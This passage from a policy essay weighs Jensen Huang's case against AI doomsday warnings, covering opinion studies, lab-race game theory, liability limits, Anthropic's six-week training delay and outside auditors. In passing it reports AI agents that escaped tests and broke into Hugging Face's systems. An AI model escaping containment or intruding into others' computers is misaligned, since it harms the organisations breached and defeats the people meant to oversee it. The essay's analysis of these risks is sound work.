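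The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about doomsday rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Throughout, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

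Another survey analysis, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), has a similar result, though it shows only a correlation. People who fear that AI will become uncontrollable also tend to worry more about misinformation and weak regulation, so most people's worries about AI seem to go together.

Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or". A person can easily hold two worries at once, but a parliamentary committee with limited time may have to choose between them. The experiments measured what people thought a few minutes after reading headlines, not what newspapers print, which laws get a hearing or where research money goes. If doomsday warnings do distract anyone, it is probably the people who make those decisions.

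### What longer warnings do

Reading several pages about catastrophe changes people more than skimming headlines does. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which, between January and May 2026, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three published articles on the severe dangers of AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning their answers were that many times as likely if the reading had changed this view as if it hadn't.

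The readers also lost some confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37), which would bother Huang, since testing is his main remedy. But there was no control group, and the questions about testing, unlike the question about society, were different before and after the reading, so some of the drop may come from the change in questions.

On jobs, by contrast, Hou and colleagues found evidence that the reading had not changed people's views on whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other human workers. The answers were seven times as likely if the reading had no effect as if it had an effect. If that holds more generally, Huang can't blame extinction warnings for students' fears about their careers. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising because the articles were about catastrophe.

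A live event had a larger effect on some people. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes and then took questions and objections for most of an hour. Soares also co-wrote the study of the event, which surveyed 89 people before and after. Those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) acknowledges that the audience had chosen to attend and that its average estimate was about 50% before the talk.

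The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest increase of any group. Their confidence grew after only an hour, about something that Hinton calls a wild guess. This is a small harm, if it is one, but it is close to what Huang objects to.

### Is policy following science fiction?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which would most and least move them to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last of the six themes, which is some evidence against the idea that extinction warnings drive policy by getting people to demand it. The method only ranks messages against one another, so extinction messages may still persuade some people, and the test took place almost a year before Coxon's post.

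The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026 to find messages that would build support for safety rules. A few focus groups are no substitute for a poll, but *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six proposed policies, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Their existing concerns about jobs, children, privacy and data centres were enough for them to support the policies.

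In the first round, participants heard a script that gave Musk, Altman and Amodei's worry as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which persuaded far more people. Participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as Huang might have predicted, although they had already heard Hollywood mentioned in the script. They changed their minds because of the real break-in, which most had never heard of and many found horrifying.

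### When a harmful warning is worth giving

Suppose Huang is right about all four harms. A fire alarm also frightens people and interrupts their work, but that is an objection to sounding it only when there is no fire. In 2023 the editors of Nature called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and asked people to talk about actual risks instead. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

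Whether the warnings are worth the harm they do depends heavily on the probability of extinction. As a rough calculation, suppose they frighten 100,000 young people away from college, and each loses $500,000 over a lifetime, for a total of $50 billion. American regulators typically spend around $10 million to prevent one death, so the harm is comparable to about 5,000 deaths. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, AI's expected death toll is over 30 million, and the warnings would be worth the harm if they reduced the risk by about one part in 6,000. At one in 30 million, the expected toll is about 280, and the warnings would not be worth it even if they eliminated the risk.

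When Huang told Axios that scaring people away from AI is a greater danger than the ones in the warnings, he was assuming that those dangers are tiny. He can't then use the harm of scaring people as a further reason to reject the warnings. Whether a job warning does harm also depends on whether it is true. If AI is about to take over most legal work, a student who is frightened out of law school is better off.

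However, this arithmetic makes it too easy to justify almost any warning about extinction. It only works if the warning reduces the risk, and a warning can increase it. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the development of human-level AI, because his writing got so many people interested in it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both started by people who worried about AI and wanted to build it more safely than others would. A government told that AI could decide the fate of the world may also conclude that it should develop it before China does. Speeding up AI development is arguably the most serious harm that doomsday warnings have done, but Huang doesn't list it, presumably because he doesn't want AI to slow down.

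### The harm that reassurance can do

Reassurance changes opinions too. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less keen on regulation and more willing to subsidise AI. This shift amounts to complacency only if the optimism is unjustified.

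In early 2009, small tremors were shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila. A laboratory technician was predicting earthquakes from radon gas, a method that seismologists rejected, and people were frightened. To calm them, a senior civil protection official claimed on television, also without scientific basis, that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. He agreed that residents should relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. A court later convicted the official of manslaughter because some of the dead had stayed indoors after hearing his reassurance.

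The technician's forecast was still worthless. The official could have said so and added that nobody can predict earthquakes, that a large one remained unlikely, and that people in weak buildings should be ready to leave.

### Wording that both sides could accept

Huang told Klein he wanted everyone to be more "evidence based", and people who issue warnings could agree to that without giving up anything they believe. A careful warning would state what might happen, by when, how likely the speaker thinks it is and why. It would also separate what AI has already done from what the speaker is guessing. Coxon's most famous sentence doesn't include a probability, so one reader could take it to mean 1% and another 60%. Hubinger gave a number but didn't explain his reasons for it.

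This would probably also work better, since an account of one real break-in was more effective in the Engagious focus groups than the names of three famous executives.

The same standard would apply to Huang. He could say that he has seen no good evidence that AI will end civilisation, and that a lab which can't contain its experiments should close. He already believes both, and neither requires him to say that the chance is zero. People might then trust him more, since participants didn't believe the promises about health, food and the economy in the optimistic script that Engagious tested.

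Both sides could also discuss the risk to jobs separately from the risk of extinction. A student worried about the job market can choose a different course, learn to use AI tools or ask what employers want, but can do very little about a botnet.

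## Should labs slow down, and is existing law enough?

Finally, Huang argues that the doomsday warnings give governments no reason to write new rules. He thinks each company should decide how fast to move, and that courts and regulators should apply existing laws to companies that do damage. Someone who agreed with Hubinger's 10% chance of catastrophe could still accept this view, because it is about who should decide, and they might trust judges more than a new agency.

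### Huang's rule

Huang said on CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", Hong reports. He was more specific with Klein, saying that a company should not ship a product that isn't ready, and that if a lab says it has no way to contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*, 2026).

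Huang had already said at the All-In Summit on 14 September that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel out of control. He also said there that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

Dina considers going as fast as possible "irrespective of anyone else" the opposite of pacing. But Huang made safety a condition, and a lab that goes only as fast as is safe will slow down when it needs to. A lab that acts "irrespective of anyone else" also has no reason to race its rivals.

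So the remarks don't conflict, but they leave each company to judge how fast is too fast. Scribner reported Huang's condition for pausing as "if they feel that their company is out of control". OpenAI did not feel this way during the first nine days after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

As Klein pointed out, those agents ran on unreleased models, which a rule about shipping doesn't cover. Huang's rule about closing labs does cover experiments, but in 冷眸's account, a lab that knows what went wrong and only has to fix it has an ordinary engineering problem. A lab must close only if it says that it can't contain its experiments at all, and few companies would say that about themselves.

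It also isn't clear who would close the lab. A court can order a company to stop doing something dangerous, but someone would have to sue and persuade a judge before the harm occurred. If Huang wants a government to have the power to close AI labs in particular, he is asking for a new rule about a harm that hasn't happened yet.

### The employees' letter

Klein also asked Huang about *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter from lab employees. It had 1,134 signatures in July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by the time of the interview. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

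The letter is short and fairly mild, and it doesn't mention extinction. It warns that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. It argues that society "may need the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Its one request is that the American government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing.

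ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) goes further in its headline than the letter, which asks for a way to slow down but not for a slowdown yet. Some signatories want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the means of coordination without waiting for the government.

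Huang rejected the claim that competition pushes AI companies to launch untested products. "These are companies with agency", he told Klein, and he couldn't accept that some 400 million Americans were pushing them to do so. But the letter attributes the pressure to rival companies and countries, not the American public.

He also compared labs to a car company, which can and must hold back a car it knows is unsafe. But General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags, even though some of its engineers knew about the fault. GM's own compensation fund eventually linked 124 deaths to the fault. The company had the agency to act sooner and a strong legal incentive to do so.

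The comparison is also weak because a lab that slows down removes only its own share of the risk, and its staff could still die because of a competitor's mistake. When a car company withdraws a dangerous model, its customers are safer whatever its rivals do.

### A game for two labs

Labs can have agency and still be stuck in a race. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how good the result is for each lab, with Lab A's listed first.

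| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, even though nobody forces them to and each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

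Huang has a good answer to this in liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused by one's product or conduct. Suppose racing makes an accident more likely, so that a lab that races pays damages worth 3 points on average.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Lab A races** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Now each lab does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. The labs need no agreement, new agency or exemption from competition law. The law doesn't have to impose as much as 3 points, because racing gains a lab only 1 point in either column of the first table. Any expected liability above 1 point is enough.

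The second table assumes that courts can make both labs pay. An American court would have much more trouble collecting from a lab in China. If only the American lab faces liability, it slows and the Chinese lab races, so the American lab gets 1 and the Chinese lab gets 4. That is worse for the American lab than the original race. People who oppose pacing because China would not slow down should worry about strict liability for the same reason, though Huang doesn't seem to.

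Labs may also be able to escape the race without any law, because they compete year after year. Suppose each lab will slow for as long as the other does, but will race forever once the other has raced. A lab that breaks ranks gains 1 point this year and loses 1 point in every later year. If it gives each year a fraction *w* of the weight it gives the year before, its total loss is:

*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w* / (1 − *w*)

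This is at least 1 when *w* is at least a half, so labs that care enough about the future can keep slowing down. But *w* also has to account for the chance that there will be no competition next year. A lab that thinks recursive self-improvement will probably settle the race within a year will have a *w* below a half and will race. The people most afraid of fast progress therefore have the most reason to think that labs can't restrain themselves.

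The arrangement also works only if each lab can tell whether the other has slowed, which is one reason to let outside evaluators into labs. But *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which teams can skimp on safety to go faster, and finds that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's progress. A team that knows it is only slightly behind is tempted to take risks to catch up.

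### Anthropic slows down alone

The race argument was tested in the autumn. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which is what Huang tells labs to do with a product that isn't ready.

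This supports Huang, because a lab in a close race chose to slow down without a new law or an exemption from an existing one. It is a little awkward for Amodei, who had signed a letter stressing the pressure on companies not to slow down.

However, Amodei (2026) offers an explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company known for responsible practices attracts better recruits and sometimes customers, so its rivals copy the practices. In the game, a benefit of more than 1 point for slowing would have the same effect as the liability. Amodei admits that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real", and he doesn't say how long a delay a good reputation would make up for.

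A six-week delay may be too short to be much of a test. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is presumably small because Anthropic's other research continued and the delayed model will benefit from what its researchers learned in the meantime.

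Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since releasing a model late may lose customers for Anthropic without much affecting when dangerous AI arrives. If so, the company gave up a lot for a small public benefit, and few companies will want to do that often. But Lifland's estimate covers only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than three days.

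Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a longer one, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates how much each would delay two milestones:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
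| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from a very uncertain model, and they assume labs keep to the waiting period throughout. The 60-to-90-day estimate also generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Still, a 14-day wait achieves more than a six-week delay to one training run because it repeats with each better model.

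### What Amodei wants the law to do

Amodei's essay proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the labs. The fourth principle is the waiting period, and the fifth is pacing. Amodei also thinks the government should be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, even if the company only wants to use it internally.

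| What a lab does | Huang's rule | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model | The lab decides, unless it can't contain its experiments | Risk assessment, and the government can block it |
| Uses the model internally | The same | The same |
| Uses the model to build a better one | The same | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Sells the model | The lab must not sell it if it is unsafe | Outside testing, and the government can block it |

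The first three rows cover what happened in July, when the models that did most of the damage were not on sale. Huang's rule is weakest in those cases. It is also weak on recursive self-improvement, because a lab could develop several generations of AI without releasing any of them.

The government could easily abuse the power to block a model, or use it badly. Lifland supports giving it the power but expects disputed judgement calls, because nobody yet knows how to assess these risks reliably. Officials may delay a cure by blocking a safe model, or give a dangerous one undeserved authority by approving it. A president could also use the power against a company he dislikes, which is a real possibility for Anthropic.

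Amodei is closer to Huang on whether to stop altogether. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Huang made much the same promise about Nvidia, and each man would be judging his own company.

Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American law could therefore use up that lead while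 most of the work of reducing the risk remained to be done.

Huang is closer to the letter on this point than he sounds. According to 冷眸, he told Klein that the United States and China need to cooperate on AI safety because unsafe AI in either country would hurt everyone. To do that, they would probably need some of the tools the letter asks for.

### Actual and hypothetical harm

Huang told a G20 event in September that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he wants governments to use existing laws before they write new ones. Trump has taken the same view of criminal and civil law. But Huang doesn't object to regulation as such, according to 董静. 虎嗅网 reports that he said at the All-In Summit that he wanted regulation to follow engineering standards.

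Rules about imagined dangers can be very bad. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour on country roads and required someone to walk in front of them, at first with a red flag. Parliament didn't exempt light vehicles until 1896, when the French and Germans were already building cars. A legislature that tried to regulate superintelligence now might write rules that are just as bad.

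But many useful laws deal with harm that hasn't happened. The police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone, and an airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. Huang's own company also puts most of its effort into finding faults before they can hurt a customer.

Waiting for actual harm before passing a law can work, but people get hurt first. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test the medicine for safety. Inspectors could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. A country can recover from a mistake of that size and learn from it, but the people issuing doomsday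 warnings are worried about mistakes that would kill everyone.

Even on Huang's terms, governments now have something to regulate, because AI agents have escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. A rule on how labs must isolate agents during tests would address actual harm, even narrowly defined. It would also reduce the chance of the botnet Amodei fears, which is still hypothetical. Huang could support such a rule without changing his mind about doomsday.

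### Have the labs asked for relief from the law?

Huang says the labs don't really want more laws. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", he told CBS. He told Klein that he had never before heard chief executives ask for relief from antitrust (competition) law or product liability law so that they could pace themselves.

The employees' letter doesn't mention antitrust or liability law, let alone request an exemption from either. However, an international effort to pace AI might eventually need an exception to competition law. None of Amodei's five principles would free a company from liability, and most would give it new duties. Huang is therefore wrong if he means that these proposals are mainly a request for exemptions.

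Huang has a point about antitrust, because a court could treat an agreement between labs to train smaller models, or to train them later, as an illegal agreement to limit production. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face a lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development, according to TechSpot. The plaintiffs call the plan self-serving. Antitrust law, one of the existing laws that Huang wants governments to apply, would therefore make it harder for labs to slow down together.

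The labs could get round this without an exemption by asking Congress to set the pace. Companies may lawfully lobby together for a law even if it would restrict competition, and if it passed, the labs would only be obeying it. But it would be a new rule, which Huang also opposes.

The evidence on product liability is more mixed. In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would exempt developers that published safety reports from liability for certain very large disasters, unless they had caused them intentionally or recklessly. That is what Huang was complaining about, but Anthropic opposed the bill.

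In July 2024, Anthropic took a position close to Huang's present one. It asked California's legislators to change a safety bill, SB 1047, so that it relied mainly on holding companies liable after a disaster and much less on enforcing precautions beforehand. The governor vetoed the bill, and Anthropic has since moved towards rules that apply before anything goes wrong. AI agents were far less capable in 2024, so it would be unfair to call this change inconsistent.

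### When a company can't pay

Huang's best argument for existing law is the liability, which he told Klein is "incredible" and could be criminal as well as civil. If executives expect to lose everything after a disaster, they should be careful even without a regulator.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained why this fails for very large harms. A company can't pay more than it has, so any damage beyond that amount doesn't affect how careful it decides to be, and it takes too little care.

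Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is:

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

If the company has $500 billion, the most it can expect to pay is:

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

Now suppose the company could remove the risk entirely for $20 billion. Doing so would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, but the company would save only $5 billion, because the other $95 billion of harm would fall on other people. The company therefore has no financial reason to do it.

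Because of this, the second table of the game no longer holds. Suppose each point is worth $20 billion, so a lab gains $20 billion by racing. If the lab had to pay in full, its expected liability would be 5 points, or $100 billion, and it would slow down. But it can expect to pay at most a quarter of a point, or $5 billion, so it races.

A company's market value overstates its ability to pay damages. Anthropic may be worth close to $2 trillion, but most of that value reflects investors' hope of future profits, which would disappear after a disaster. The investors would lose only what they had put in. Bankruptcy can further complicate claims for damages. General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, and the company that took over its business argued for years that it did not owe damages for ignition-switch accidents before then. A bankruptcy judge largely agreed, but an appeals court ruled against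 the company in 2016.

Prison is a better deterrent in this respect, because executives can lose their freedom no matter how little money their company has. But prosecutors usually have to prove that a particular person knew about the danger or was reckless. GM paid $900 million to settle a criminal case over its defective ignition switches, and prosecutors charged no individual.

Existing law also fits the summer's incidents poorly. Product liability covers products a company has supplied to someone, and OpenAI had not supplied these models to anyone. Computer-crime laws generally apply to people who meant to break in. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence.

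The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages for near misses, to make up for disasters that no company could pay for. In the example above, if a near miss had a 50% chance of happening, a court would have to charge the company $200 billion, which it could pay, to make it bear the full $100 billion of expected harm. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss, and OpenAI's agents took only a limited amount of data from Hugging Face, so Weil's plan would need new law.

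Congress dealt with this problem in 1957, when it made operators of nuclear power stations carry insurance and capped what they could owe after an accident. Huang would dislike the cap, but the operators also needed a federal licence and had inspectors in their plants, so relief from liability need not mean less regulation.

A company can expect to pay no damages for causing extinction, since there would be no court to order them and nobody to receive them. Liability can still reduce the risk indirectly. A lab that isolates its agents properly to avoid being sued over a break-in will also make a worse escape less likely. This is a reason to enforce existing law more strictly, and Huang is right about that. But liability gives companies no reason to take precautions that matter only in the very worst cases, because those precautions don't reduce the damages they expect to pay.

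### Auditors by the end of the year

Huang does support bringing independent safety auditors into the labs. He told Klein that AI companies could have them, as financial companies do. Dina describes this as backing part of the employees' letter, but the letter doesn't mention auditors. His suggestion is much closer to Amodei's second and third principles.

Huang's comparison with finance implies more than he may intend. Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have audits. Auditors also check accounts against detailed rules that the whole profession uses, and AI safety has no comparable rules yet.

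Even compulsory audits can fail if the auditor depends on the client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then created a body to inspect auditors and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. People trust financial auditors partly because of rules like these, and Huang says AI doesn't need new rules of this kind.

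On 29 September, Nvidia and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

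The accord suits Huang because it provides outside audits without a new law and comes from a president who agrees with him about doomsday warnings. It may also be stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission can already act against a company that misleads its customers by breaking a public promise. Huang's rule would require a lab to close if an auditor reported that it could not contain its experiments, but under a voluntary accord the lab would presumably have to agree to close.
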